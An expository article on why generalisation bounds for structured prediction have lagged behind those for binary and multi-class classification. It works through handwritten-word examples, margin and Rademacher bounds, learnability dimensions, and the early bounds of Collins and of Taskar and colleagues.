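# Generalisation bounds for structured prediction: why they have lagged behind those for binary and multi-class classification

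## What is structured prediction, and what does a generalisation bound say?

Structured prediction is machine learning in which each output has several interdependent parts. A binary classifier returns one of two labels, such as spam or not spam, and a multi-class classifier returns one label from a longer list, such as a digit from 0 to 9. A structured predictor returns an object with many parts, such as a grammatical tag for every word in a sentence, a parse tree, or a division of a photograph into regions. It chooses the parts jointly because the right value for one part depends on the values of its neighbours.

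By 2005 engineers had several good training methods for structured prediction, but theory developed more slowly. In *Structured Prediction Theory Based on Factor Graph Complexity*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2016) still contrasted a "plethora of algorithms" with relatively few theoretical studies. This theory consists mostly of generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a trained predictor can do on new data than on its training data.

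### Reading a handwritten word

Taskar, Guestrin and Koller trained predictors to read handwritten words in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003). They had about 6,100 words from 150 people, with each letter stored as a grid of 16 by 8 black-or-white pixels. In each of ten runs they trained on about 600 words and tested on about 5,500. The words average about 8 letters. Their first letters were capitalised, so they were removed from Stanford's *OCR dataset* to keep only lowercase.

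Suppose, for simplicity, that every word has l = 8 letters, each from k = 26 classes. The joint label space, the set of all possible complete outputs, then contains 26^8 ≈ 2.1 × 10^11 words. Most of them are gibberish, but the set-up includes them, and 600 training words can cover at most 600 of them.

Treating each eight-letter word as its own class gives a multi-class problem with 200 billion classes, nearly all without any examples. Classifying each letter separately gives eight manageable 26-way problems, but it ignores the fact that u usually follows q. Taskar and colleagues found that a joint model, which uses such dependencies, did about as well with plain pixel features as letter-by-letter classifiers did with much richer features built from products of pixels.

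Structured predictors avoid both extremes with a scoring function h(x, y), which assigns a number to every pair of an input x (here, the eight letter images) and a candidate output y (a word). The prediction is the candidate with the highest score, and inference is the search for it:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; h(x,y).$$

Scoring all 2.1 × 10^11 candidates one by one would be hopeless, so practitioners restrict the scoring function to a sum of small terms:

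$$h(x,y) = \sum_{f \in F} h_f(x, y_f).$$

Each f is a factor, and its term depends on the input and on only a few parts of the output, written y_f. A factor graph is a diagram that shows which parts of the output each factor's term depends on.

For handwriting, the natural graph is a chain, with one factor for letters 1 and 2, another for letters 2 and 3, and so on up to letters 7 and 8. That makes |F| = 7 factors, each with d = 26 × 26 = 676 configurations. (The evidence from a single letter's image can go into any factor that includes that letter.) Together, these 7 × 676 = 4,732 factor scores determine the scores of all 200 billion words.

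They also make exact inference fast. The Viterbi algorithm moves along the word from left to right and, for each of the 26 letters possible at the current position, keeps only the best-scoring partial word ending in that letter. Each step compares 26 continuations for each of 26 letters, and after seven steps the algorithm has found the best complete word. Larger factors capture more context but require more computation, since a factor over three adjacent letters has 17,576 configurations. Cortes and colleagues set |F| = l for pairwise networks, which is one more than the number of factors in a chain, but the difference is small for an eight-letter word.

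### Counting mistakes

Suppose the true word is "standing" and the predictor returns "slanding". Hamming loss is the share of parts predicted wrongly, here one letter in eight, or 0.125. Exact-match loss is 1 if any part is wrong, so here it is 1, the same as for "qqqqqqqq". Some papers count the wrong parts instead of taking their share, which multiplies Hamming loss by l, the number of parts.

The choice of loss matters even for the same predictor. If each letter of an eight-letter word is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, Hamming loss averages 0.05 while exact-match loss averages 1 − 0.95^8, about 0.34. In general, exact-match loss is at least as large as Hamming loss and at most l times as large. In *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005) argued that exact-match loss suits most structured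 outputs badly, because a parse tree with one wrong node should be treated differently from one that is wrong throughout. For a password, though, exact match is probably the right loss.

Write L for whichever loss the task uses. The expected loss R(h) is its average over new examples, and the training loss is its average over the m training examples:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat y(x), y)\big], \qquad \hat R_S(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\hat y(x_i), y_i).$$

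People care about expected loss but cannot observe it. Training loss is easy to observe, but it tends to understate expected loss because training selected h to make it small.

### Margins, surrogate losses and three ways to train

The margin measures how decisively a predictor gets an example right. It is the score of the correct output minus the score of the best wrong one:

$$\rho_h(x,y) = h(x,y) - \max_{y' \neq y} h(x,y').$$

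If the correct word "standing" scores 14.2 and its closest rival "slanding" scores 13.7, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means a wrong prediction. The score is often the dot product of a weight vector w and a feature vector, so doubling w doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Margin theorems therefore cap the length of w, because a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights.

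Minimising the task loss directly is hard because most small changes to the weights leave the predicted word unchanged. The training loss is therefore flat except where it jumps, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the weights. Training methods instead minimise a surrogate loss, usually a convex function that is never smaller than the task loss. Cortes and colleagues gave a recipe that produces the common surrogates. For each wrong word y', it combines the word's loss, u = L(y', y), and the correct word's lead over it, v = h(x, y) − h(x, y'), into a penalty that is at least u whenever v is zero or negative. The surrogate loss is the largest of these penalties over all wrong words.

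Three methods recur in the theory.

- Conditional random fields, which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, in *Conditional Random Fields*, introduced in 2001, turn scores into probabilities: the probability of a word is proportional to e^h(x,y), normalised over all possible words. Training maximises the probability of the correct words, and the resulting loss is convex.
- Max-margin Markov networks, the method of Taskar and colleagues, require the correct word to lead every wrong word by an amount that grows with the number of wrong letters, and penalise any shortfall: max(0, u − v).
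- Structural support vector machines (structural SVMs), from Tsochantaridis and colleagues, extend the idea to arbitrary losses. One version asks for a lead of 1 over every wrong word and multiplies the shortfall by the loss: max(0, u(1 − v)).

The max-margin Markov network and structural SVM penalties can differ on the same example. Let u count wrong letters, and suppose the correct word "standing" outscores "slanding" by 0.5 and "slandinq" by 1.2, with every other word too far behind to matter. The max-margin Markov network penalty is the larger of 1 − 0.5 and 2 − 1.2, which is 0.8. The structural SVM penalty is 0.5, because "slandinq" adds no penalty once the correct word leads it by at least 1. Both penalties are positive although the prediction is correct, as is normal for a surrogate.

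### What a bound guarantees

A typical generalisation bound has this form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every scoring function h in a class H satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \text{complexity}(H, m, \delta).$$

The probability is over the random draw of the training sample, so with δ = 0.05, at most one training sample in twenty would make the inequality fail. Because the bound holds for every h, it holds for whichever h training selects. The guarantee also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new examples come from that same distribution. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where no such guarantee holds. The handwriting data slightly violate the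 independence assumption, since 150 people wrote the 6,100 words, about 40 each, and words in one person's hand resemble each other.

The simplest bound takes two steps, and the textbook's derivation goes as follows. Fix a single predictor before looking at the sample, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Its losses on the m examples are independent numbers with mean R(h), so their average behaves like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average falls short of its mean by ε or more:

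$$P\big(R(h) \ge \hat R_S(h) + \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2m). For 600 words and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.050. The same formula applies to a held-out test set, and with 5,500 test words ε falls to about 0.017. A test set is the better way to measure how good one finished predictor is. Generalisation bounds are useful because they cover a whole class of predictors in advance and show what the gap depends on.

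The coin argument does not apply to a trained predictor, because training selects h after seeing the sample. The textbook illustrates this with the task of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day, using a class that contains every possible mapping from IDs to answers. If the sample contains half of the students, some mapping fits all of them but can only guess on the other half, so its training loss is zero and its expected loss is at least a quarter.

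The repair for a class of M predictors is a union bound. Allow each predictor a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that the training loss is misleading for any of them is then at most the sum of these M allowances, which is δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M predictors at once,

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Selection costs only the logarithm of M. With 600 words, the added term is 0.091 for a thousand predictors and 0.118 for a million.

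The derivation does not use the number of possible outputs. It needs a loss between 0 and 1, so it applies to Hamming loss over 26^8 words as well as to the error of a spam filter. The size of the output matters only through M, but M grows quickly. A plain linear chain has 26 × 128 = 3,328 weights that link letters to pixels and 676 for pairs of adjacent letters, 4,004 in all. Even if each weight could take only two values, M would be 2^4004 and the added term would be 1.52.

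A bound of 1.52 on Hamming loss is vacuous, meaning that it is larger than the greatest possible loss, which is 1. With ordinary 32-bit weights the term would be 8.6, and even the two-value version needs about 139,000 training words before it falls to 0.1. Deep networks have far more weights, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers why bounds based on classical parameter counting are often vacuous for them. A bound below 1 can also be uninformative. Guessing letters at random gives a Hamming loss of 25/26, about 0.96, so a bound of 0.97 does not show that a predictor is better than random guessing. A vacuous bound may still correctly describe how the gap shrinks with more data, but it gives no useful guarantee for any particular predictor.

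### The margin bound for two classes

Counting is wasteful because it treats two predictors with almost identical weights as two separate risks. Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measure of how well a class of functions F can fit noise:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In words: toss a coin for each training input, find the function in the class whose values line up best with the tosses, and average the result over all possible tosses. A class with only one function gets 0. A class of functions with values ±1 that can reproduce every pattern of tosses gets 1, and its fit to the training data is no evidence of anything.

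In binary classification the label y is +1 or −1, the predictor returns the sign of f(x), and the margin is y·f(x). (This is half the score gap defined above, if one sets h(x, y) = y·f(x).) In 2002 Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, proved a bound that has become standard. Fix a margin level ρ in advance. For a class that contains −f whenever it contains f, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

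$$P\big(y f(x) \le 0\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : y_i f(x_i) \le \rho\} \;+\; \frac{4}{\rho}\,\mathfrak R_m(F) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The left side is the chance of misclassifying a new example. The fraction on the right is the margin loss, the share of training examples that f gets wrong or gets right by no more than ρ. The complexity term divides 𝔑_m(F), the Rademacher complexity averaged over training samples, by ρ, so the ability to fit noise matters less when the margins are wide. The square root is the Hoeffding term again, which is 0.050 for 600 examples.

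The factor 4/ρ is the product of two others. The proof replaces the abrupt step between right and wrong with a ramp that falls from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin ρ, and so has slope 1/ρ. Comparing the sample average with the true average using random signs (symmetrisation) contributes a factor of 2, and passing from the ramp back to f (contraction) contributes a factor of 2/ρ.

For linear classifiers with weight vectors of length at most Λ and inputs of length at most r, the complexity is at most Λr/√m, regardless of the number of weights. This is because the weight vector that best fits the random signs points along the signed sum of the inputs, and the signs mostly cancel, so that sum has an average length of at most r√m. For a classifier that tells a handwritten n from a u, with 600 training letters and Λ = r = 1, the complexity term is 0.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.63 at ρ = 0.1, where the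 bound is vacuous again. A larger ρ shrinks this term but makes more training examples count as errors, so the useful setting lies somewhere in between.

Later work has nearly settled the question for linear classifiers with two classes. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) recount in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* that Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such margin bounds in 1999 with an extra factor of ln² m, which Bartlett and Mendelson removed in 2002. Larsen and Schalburg then proved an upper bound that matches a lower bound from 2020 up to a constant. When no training example has a margin of ρ or less, the gap shrinks roughly like ln(ρ²m)/(ρ²m), much faster than the 1/(ρ√m) of the bound above. They don't state a value for their constant, so we can't calculate the bound for 600 letters. These results cover only a single real-valued score and two labels. According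 to *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025), when the output has many parts, the dependencies among them complicate the direct use of Rademacher tools.

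## Why do the bounds for binary and multi-class classification not carry over directly?

A simple way to bound the error on handwritten words is to treat every possible word as a separate class and apply a multi-class bound. Such bounds limit the probability of a wrong prediction, which for words is the expected exact-match loss. For eight-letter words, the number of classes, c, is 26^8, or about 2.1 × 10^11. Whether this approach works depends mostly on how fast the bound grows with c, and newer bounds grow much more slowly with c than those available in 2002.

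### How the multi-class bounds improved

Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved the two-class margin bound in 2002 and extended it to c classes in the same paper. The complexity term in the extended bound is 8c(2c − 1)/ρ times the Rademacher complexity of the single-class scores, so it grows with the square of c. One factor of c arises because the margin depends on which class is correct, so the proof separates the examples by correct class and adds up c terms. The other arises because each term contains a maximum over the c − 1 wrong classes, and the proof bounds the complexity of a maximum by twice the sum of the complexities of the functions inside it.

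Koltchinskii and Panchenko's bound is data-dependent, meaning its terms can be estimated from the training sample. According to *Multi-class SVMs* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2015), Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed (2014) made the growth of data-dependent bounds linear in the number of classes, c. They replaced the margin with the smaller of the margin and a fixed constant. This quantity compares the correct class with all c classes, including itself, so it has the same form for every example and the proof no longer has to separate the examples by correct class. The complexity term became 4c/ρ times the single-class complexity.

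Lei and colleagues then addressed the sum over wrong classes. The usual multi-class support vector machine limits the combined length of all c weight vectors, so a long vector for one class leaves less length for the others. Adding up the complexities class by class ignores this and lets every vector reach the full limit. With two classes and one weight each, the constraint keeps the pair of weights inside a circle of radius 1, while the sum lets the pair lie anywhere in the square around that circle, whose corners are √2 from the centre. With c classes, the corners are √c away.

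To keep the classes together, Lei and colleagues used a comparison theorem for Gaussian random processes (Slepian's lemma). In their bound, every training example has c independent random numbers, one per class, and the complexity is the best alignment the weights can achieve with all of them. Under a limit on the combined length of the c weight vectors, the weights gain a little from every class, and the total grows like √c. Under a limit on the sum of their separate lengths, the best alignment puts all the weight on the class whose random numbers add up to the most. The largest of c random quantities grows very slowly with c, so this version of the bound is logarithmic in c, but the limit on the sum is much stricter.

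Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, also obtained logarithmic growth with the number of classes under the ordinary limit on the combined length of the weight vectors. Earlier proofs measured changes in the scores by Euclidean length, so tiny changes to many scores could add up to a large one. The new proof uses the fact that the maximum score changes by no more than the largest change in any single score.

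Lei and colleagues suggest that this took until 2017 because early theorists did not need to handle many classes. The Iris dataset has three, the MNIST digits have ten, and most datasets in the popular UCI collection have no more than several dozen. Problems with tens or hundreds of thousands of classes came later.

### Two hundred billion classes

The table evaluates each bound at c = 26^8 and m = 600, using the bound's published constants. The limit on the weights (Λ), the norm of the inputs (r) and the margin level (ρ) are all set to 1, so Λr/ρ = 1. The complexity term is added to the training loss, so a value above 1 makes the bound vacuous.

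| Growth with c | Bound | Complexity term, 600 words | Training words needed for a term of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Koltchinskii and Panchenko | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.9 × 10^47 |
| Linear | Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed | 3.4 × 10^10 | 7.0 × 10^23 |
| Square root | Lei and colleagues, 2015, combined length limited | 300,000 | 5.3 × 10^13 |
| Logarithmic | Lei and colleagues, 2017, combined length limited | 820 | 1.7 billion |
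| Logarithmic | Lei and colleagues, 2015, sum of lengths limited | 15 | 141,000 |

All five bounds are vacuous with a training set of 600 handwritten words. The square-root bound would need 256 training examples for every possible word, including nonsense words. Only the logarithmic bounds could become non-vacuous with a dataset that someone could feasibly collect, such as 141,000 handwritten words.

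Even that estimate is too low, because it assumes Λr/ρ = 1, which is unrealistic here. Suppose the 600 training words are all different. Nearly all of the rival words have no examples and score about zero, so a margin of 1 on an input of norm 1 requires a weight vector of norm about 1 for the correct word. Together, 600 such vectors have a Euclidean norm of about 24.5, and their individual norms sum to 600. Multiplying through, the logarithmic terms rise to roughly 20,000 and 9,000.

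Even an ideal bound of Λr/(ρ√m), with no dependence on c and a constant of 1, would equal 24.5/24.5 = 1, which is vacuous. A better proof technique would not help, because a learner with separate weights for each word cannot read a word that is missing from its training set.

### Where the number of outputs enters

The number of possible words is therefore only part of the problem, and alone it is harmless, because the finite-class bound, √(ln(M/δ)/2m), depends on the number of predictors, M, and not on the number of outputs. With the same 26^8 words, loss and data, the bound's added term changes greatly with whether words share weights. The chain shares 4,004 weights across all words, and with two possible values per weight its added term is 1.52. A separate weight vector for each word takes 1,024 weights per word, one for each pixel of the eight images, or 2.1 × 10^14 in all. With two values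 per weight, the same formula then gives about 350,000.

*Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction* (Mustafa, Lei and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the scores change, the margin loss changes by at most 2/ρ times the largest change in any single score, however many outputs there are.

The difficulty arises when a proof has to handle the maximum over wrong outputs. A margin bound compares the score of the correct word with the highest score among the 208,827,064,575 wrong words, and replacing that maximum with a sum adds one term per wrong word. With three species of iris, the sum would have only two terms. The finite-class bound avoids the maximum by using only the loss of the word that the predictor returns, but it has to count predictors, which makes it loose. Later proofs for structured prediction avoid the large sum by working with the scores of factor configurations,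 4,732 per input in the chain, instead of the scores of whole words.

### What else changes when outputs have parts

A multi-class bound limits the probability of any error, whereas most structured tasks use a graded loss. A bound on exact-match loss is also a valid bound on Hamming loss, but it can be eight times too large for an eight-letter word. Other losses do not compare words position by position. If the true word is "standing" and the prediction is "tandings", all eight positions are wrong and Hamming loss is at its maximum of 1, but the edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, is only 2. According to Cortes and colleagues, a basic reason structured prediction is harder to analyse than classification is that the result depends on both the loss and the factor graph, and a proof has to exploit both because the number of outputs is often exponential in the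 size of the graph.

The chain also differs from the standard multi-class setting in how it shares weights. In the multi-class setting, each class has its own block of weights, and the feature vector for a class is zero outside its block. In the chain, the same weights link pixels to the letter a wherever it occurs in any word. This sharing lets the chain recognise words that were not in the training data, but it also complicates proofs that handle the parts one at a time.

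*Large Margin Boltzmann Machines and Large Margin Sigmoid Belief Networks* (Miao and Rao, 2010) studies two models that tag images with several related labels, and bounds each model's complexity by adding up the complexities of its parts. In the undirected model, a feature that connects several labels belongs to the term of each of those labels, so the sum counts it repeatedly. This loosens the bound by the square root of the number of labels in the largest connected group. The directed model avoids the repeated counting by assigning each feature to a single label.

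The parts of one output also depend on one another. The 600 training words contain about 4,800 letters, but Hoeffding's inequality requires independent losses, and letters in the same word share a writer and a spelling. *On Certified Generalization in Structured Prediction* (Boll and Schnörr, 2023) describes this dependence as violating the common assumption of independent draws. Counting each word as a single example avoids this problem but may discard information.

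Finally, the predictor in the theorem picks the highest-scoring output, but the program that makes the predictions may not find it. A classifier with 26 classes always finds it, because it computes all 26 scores and picks the largest. In structured prediction, the program has to search for it. The Viterbi algorithm does this exactly for a chain, but Miao and Rao point out that exact inference on a general graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If a model links every pair of letters in an eight-letter word, it has 28 factors, and the best way to continue a partial word depends on all the letters so far, so keeping only the best partial word for each final letter, as Viterbi does, is no longer guaranteed to find the best word.

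Practitioners use approximate methods for such graphs. Miao and Rao mention mean field inference, which treats the parts as independent and can produce highly biased estimates, and loopy belief propagation, which can make training diverge. A bound for the exact maximiser does not cover a program that sometimes returns a different output. Approximation also affects the training term, because computing a margin requires finding the best wrong output. If the search misses that output, the computed margin is too large and the training loss looks smaller than it is, so the bound may fail.

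### Which classes of predictors can be learned at all?

Margin bounds apply to particular kinds of predictor. A more basic question in learning theory is whether any algorithm can learn a given class of predictors. A class is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples from any distribution, finds with high probability a predictor whose error is as close as we like to that of the best predictor in the class. For classification, researchers have answered this question with a series of dimensions, each a single number assigned to the class.

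In binary classification, a class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite, and this dimension also determines roughly how many examples learning takes. The VC dimension, which dates from around 1970, is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. For example, straight lines in the plane can separate three points in all eight ways but never four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

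Natarajan extended the VC dimension to more than two labels in 1989. A class shatters a set of inputs if we can choose two different labels for each input, such as n or u for the first image and a or o for the second, so that the class contains a predictor for every combination of these choices. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. A finite Natarajan dimension is necessary for learning and, if the number of labels is finite, also sufficient.

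Lei and colleagues quote a bound by Daniely and co-authors in which the gap shrinks like √(d_N ln c / m), where d_N is the Natarajan dimension. With c = 26^8 the logarithm is only 26, so the huge label set adds little to the bound. The dimension is the bigger problem. With 600 words, and ignoring constants, the term exceeds 1 once d_N passes 23, and even a linear classifier that tells two letters apart from 128 pixels has a VC dimension of 128. This is why margins matter so much for models like the chain.

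*A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) settled an open question by showing that the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension, not the Natarajan dimension, determines learnability when the number of labels is unbounded. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had proposed the DS dimension in 2014 and proved that it must be finite for a class to be learnable. Natarajan's condition requires the class to contain every combination of two labels per input. Under the DS condition, the class only has to contain a finite set of labellings in which, for each labelling and each input, another labelling in the set differs at that input alone.

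The Natarajan and DS dimensions can differ even in a small example. Suppose one input can be labelled a, b or c and another x, y or z, and six predictors give the pairs ax, ay, by, bz, cz and cx. For each pair, there is another that differs only in the first label and one that differs only in the second, so the DS dimension is 2. No four of the pairs form a complete grid such as ax, ay, bx, by, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. Brukhim and colleagues built a far larger example, with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension, which no algorithm can learn. Their learning algorithm for classes with finite DS dimension relies on an intermediate step that predicts a short list of candidate labels instead of one. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) likewise characterises learnability by the VC dimension for two labels, the Natarajan dimension for finitely many and the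 DS dimension for infinitely many.

There are finitely many eight-letter words, so the Natarajan dimension applies to them. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *A Characterization of Multioutput Learnability*, also covered graded losses. They proved that when the output is a list of yes-or-no labels, such as tags for a photograph, a class is learnable exactly when the predictors for each single label are learnable. This holds for any bounded loss that is zero only when the whole list is right, including Hamming loss. So having many parts does not, in principle, prevent learning. However, Raman and colleagues say that their constructions are computationally inefficient and need more examples than necessary, so the result is little help with 600 training words.

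*Characterizing the Multiclass Learnability of Forgiving 0-1 Loss Functions* (Trauger, Trauger and Tewari, 2025) studies losses that forgive some mistakes, such as one that accepts any word with at most one wrong letter. In its theory, this tolerance need not make learning easier. The paper's Generalized Natarajan Dimension treats two predictions as the same only if they are acceptable for exactly the same true labels. The predictions "standing" and "slanding" are each acceptable for 201 true words, but only 26 of those words are common to both. Every prediction has a different set of true words for which it is acceptable, so the dimension is no smaller than the Natarajan dimension. The tolerance doesn't lower the dimension because a distribution can put most of its weight on the true labels where the sets differ.

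The theorem of Trauger and colleagues requires a loss that is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't extend to Hamming loss. Neither characterisation involves a factor graph. *Minimax bounds for structured prediction* (Bello, Ghoshal and Honorio, 2019) does define a dimension from the factors, for binary parts linked in pairs, but proves only that this dimension must be finite for learning to be possible.

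### How long the lag lasted

Researchers in the field have described it as behind at regular intervals.

- In 2010 Miao and Rao wrote that researchers had studied generalisation less thoroughly for structured prediction than for problems with two or more plain classes.
- In 2016 Cortes and colleagues found that existing guarantees held mainly for simple losses such as Hamming loss, and typically for specific factor graphs. The main exception was McAllester's PAC-Bayes work of 2007, which allowed any loss but only for randomised linear predictors.
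- In 2019 Bello and colleagues called results on the number of samples needed for learning "still limited", in contrast to binary and multi-class classification.
- In 2021 Mustafa and colleagues wrote that "existing theoretical analyses have several limitations", and singled out growth with the square root of d, the number of configurations per factor.

All of these researchers were introducing new bounds, so they had a reason to make the earlier work look weak. Mustafa and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the square-root dependence on d vacuous for typical problems because the number of labels grows exponentially with the size of the output. In a chain over letters, d is 676 however long the word is, and its square root is 26. Their criticism is fairer for models with large factors.

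Structured results came after the multi-class ones, but the delay varied a lot. Data-dependent bounds reached square-root growth in 2015 for multi-class problems and in 2016 for structured ones, through the work of Cortes and colleagues. Lei and colleagues note that Zhang had earlier proved a data-independent multi-class bound with the same growth. Bounds with logarithmic growth under the ordinary limit on combined length came in 2017 for multi-class problems and in 2021 for structured ones. The longest delay was for necessary conditions for learning. Natarajan gave one for multi-class problems in 1989, and Bello and colleagues gave one for binary parts in pairs thirty years later.

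The first structured bounds appeared at about the same time as the first data-dependent multi-class margin bound, which was published in 2002. Collins published a structured bound in 2001, and Taskar and colleagues published another in 2003. But both covered only Hamming loss and particular kinds of model, and a margin bound for general losses and arbitrary factor graphs did not appear until 2016.

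## What did the first margin bounds guarantee?

A useful bound for the handwriting chain must use the fact that all 26^8 words share the same 4,004 weights. Michael Collins began this line of work with a paper on parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical tree.

### Bounding the error on whole outputs

In 2001, parsers usually scored trees with probabilities estimated from counts. *Parameter Estimation for Statistical Parsing Models* (Collins, 2001) uses a toy grammar to show that this method can fail even with unlimited data. The sentences are the strings "a" (70% of the time), "aaaa" (20%) and "aaa" (10%), and each string always has the same tree. The parser chooses the wrong tree for both longer strings, an error rate of 30%, because a rule that is common in the short sentence makes wrong trees for the long ones look probable. Other weights on the same seven rules parse every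 sentence correctly. Collins therefore wanted guarantees that hold whatever distribution generates the data, as margin bounds do.

Later papers often cite the 2001 paper for the first structured bound and describe it as a bound on Hamming loss. In fact Collins only suggested there that the margin theorems probably extend to parsing, and left this to future work. The theorem appears in the extended version of 2004, and it concerns exact-match loss. Collins considers any model with a linear score and a list of candidate outputs for each input, which covers tagging as well as parsing. Divide every margin by the length of the weight vector, so that scaling the weights changes nothing. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all weights and all margin levels ρ,

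$$P(\hat y(x) \ne y) \le \frac{1}{m}\#\{i : \text{margin}_i < \rho\} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{R^2}{\rho^2}(\ln m + \ln N) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}.$$

R is the greatest possible distance between the feature vectors of a correct output and a wrong one for the same input, N is the largest number of wrong candidates for any input, and C is a constant that Collins does not specify.

The logarithm of N comes from a covering argument. A cover is a finite set of score functions such that every function in the class is close to one of them on the sample, so a union bound over the cover works for the whole infinite class. For linear functions, the logarithm of the cover's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of points on which the functions must be close. Collins counts every wrong candidate of every training example as one point, so 600 words give 600 × 26^8 ≈ 1.25 × 10^14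 points, and the logarithm of that number is 32.5. This logarithmic growth is much better than that of multi-class bounds that grow with a power of the number of classes, but ln N = l ln k still grows in proportion to the length of the word.

In an idealised version of the handwriting task, all images of the same letter are identical, each image is a vector of length 1, and the images of different letters are at right angles. Suppose each letter's weight vector is its image and the weights for letter pairs are zero. Then each correct letter adds 1 to a word's score, each wrong letter adds 0, and the whole weight vector has squared length 26. For a word of eight different letters, R² is 16, so R²/ρ² is 16 × 26 = 416, and the complexity term is 4.7 times C. At sixteen letters, both R² and ln N double, and the term rises to 9.0 times C. Real handwriting is far messier, so the true figures would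 be worse.

Collins also found a bound without N. The perceptron is an algorithm that goes through the training examples repeatedly, and whenever it predicts a wrong output it adds the features of the correct output to the weights and subtracts those of the wrong one. If some weight vector of length 1 gets every training example right with a margin of at least ρ, the perceptron makes at most (R/ρ)² mistakes before it fits all the examples. Suppose it makes b mistakes. The final weights depend only on the examples where it went wrong, so the other m − b examples serve as a kind of test set, and with probability at least 1 − δ

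$$P(\hat y(x) \ne y) \le \frac{1}{m-b}\left(b \ln\frac{em}{b} + \ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

This bound has no unspecified constant, so anyone can compute it by counting the perceptron's mistakes. With 600 words and δ = 0.05, it falls below 1 when the perceptron makes fewer than about 185 mistakes in total, and it equals 0.17 at 20 mistakes. The guarantee of at most 416 mistakes in the idealised task is too weak to bring the bound below 1 with 600 words, but would do so with about 1,330. The bound requires weights that fit every training word. Collins took it as a sign that margin bounds that don't depend on N might also exist, but left the question open.

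### Covering edges instead of words

Taskar, Guestrin and Koller reduced the dependence on length from linear to logarithmic in 2003. They made two changes to Collins's bound, which they had seen, evidently before the extended version came out as a book chapter.

One was to measure errors by Hamming loss and to scale the margin to match. Taskar and colleagues require the correct word to lead each wrong word by ρ times the number of wrong letters, so a word with five wrong letters must be five times as far behind as a word with one. This is the per-label margin. The training term of their bound uses a loss that allows for the same amount of slack:

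$$L^{\rho}(w,x) = \sup_{z}\ \frac{1}{l}\,u\big(\arg\max_y z(y)\big), \qquad |z(y) - h(x,y)| \le \rho\,u(y) \ \text{ for all } y,$$

where u(y) is the number of wrong letters in y. In words: imagine an adversary who may raise or lower the score of each word by up to ρ for every wrong letter in it, and take the worst Hamming loss that the adversary can cause. The adversary can't touch the score of the correct word, which has no wrong letters.

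In the earlier example, "standing" leads "slanding" by 0.5 and "slandinq" by 1.2. At ρ = 0.4 the adversary can close neither gap, so the perturbed loss is 0. At ρ = 0.55 "slanding" can win, so the loss is 1/8. At ρ = 1 the adversary can add 2 points to "slandinq", which has two wrong letters, so the loss rises to 2/8 even though the actual prediction is correct.

Their Theorem 6.1 applies to pairwise networks, in which every factor is an edge that joins two parts. Let R_edge be the greatest length of the feature vector of any edge, and let q be the largest number of edges that meet at one part. There is a constant K such that, for every margin level ρ > 0 and m > 1 training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

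$$\mathbb{E}\,L(w,x) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m L^{\rho}(w,x_i) + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}\left[\frac{R_{\text{edge}}^2\,\|w\|^2 q^2}{\rho^2}\big(\ln m + \ln l + \ln q + \ln k\big) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]}.$$

The left side is the expected Hamming loss. As in the two-class bound, a larger ρ raises the training term and lowers the complexity term.

The other change was to build the cover from edges, which the per-label margin makes possible. Taskar and colleagues left out the proof for lack of space, but its main step is short. Suppose that, on every edge, two weight vectors agree to within ε on the score difference between the correct configuration and any wrong one. A word with u wrong letters differs from the correct word on at most qu edges, so the two weight vectors agree to within quε on the score difference between the two words. Setting ε = ρ/q makes this ρu, exactly the slack that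 the perturbed loss allows, and produces the factor q²/ρ² in the bound. The cover therefore only has to be accurate on 600 words × 7 edges × 676 configurations, or about 2.8 million points instead of 1.25 × 10^14. The number of points is proportional to l, so its logarithm grows like ln l.

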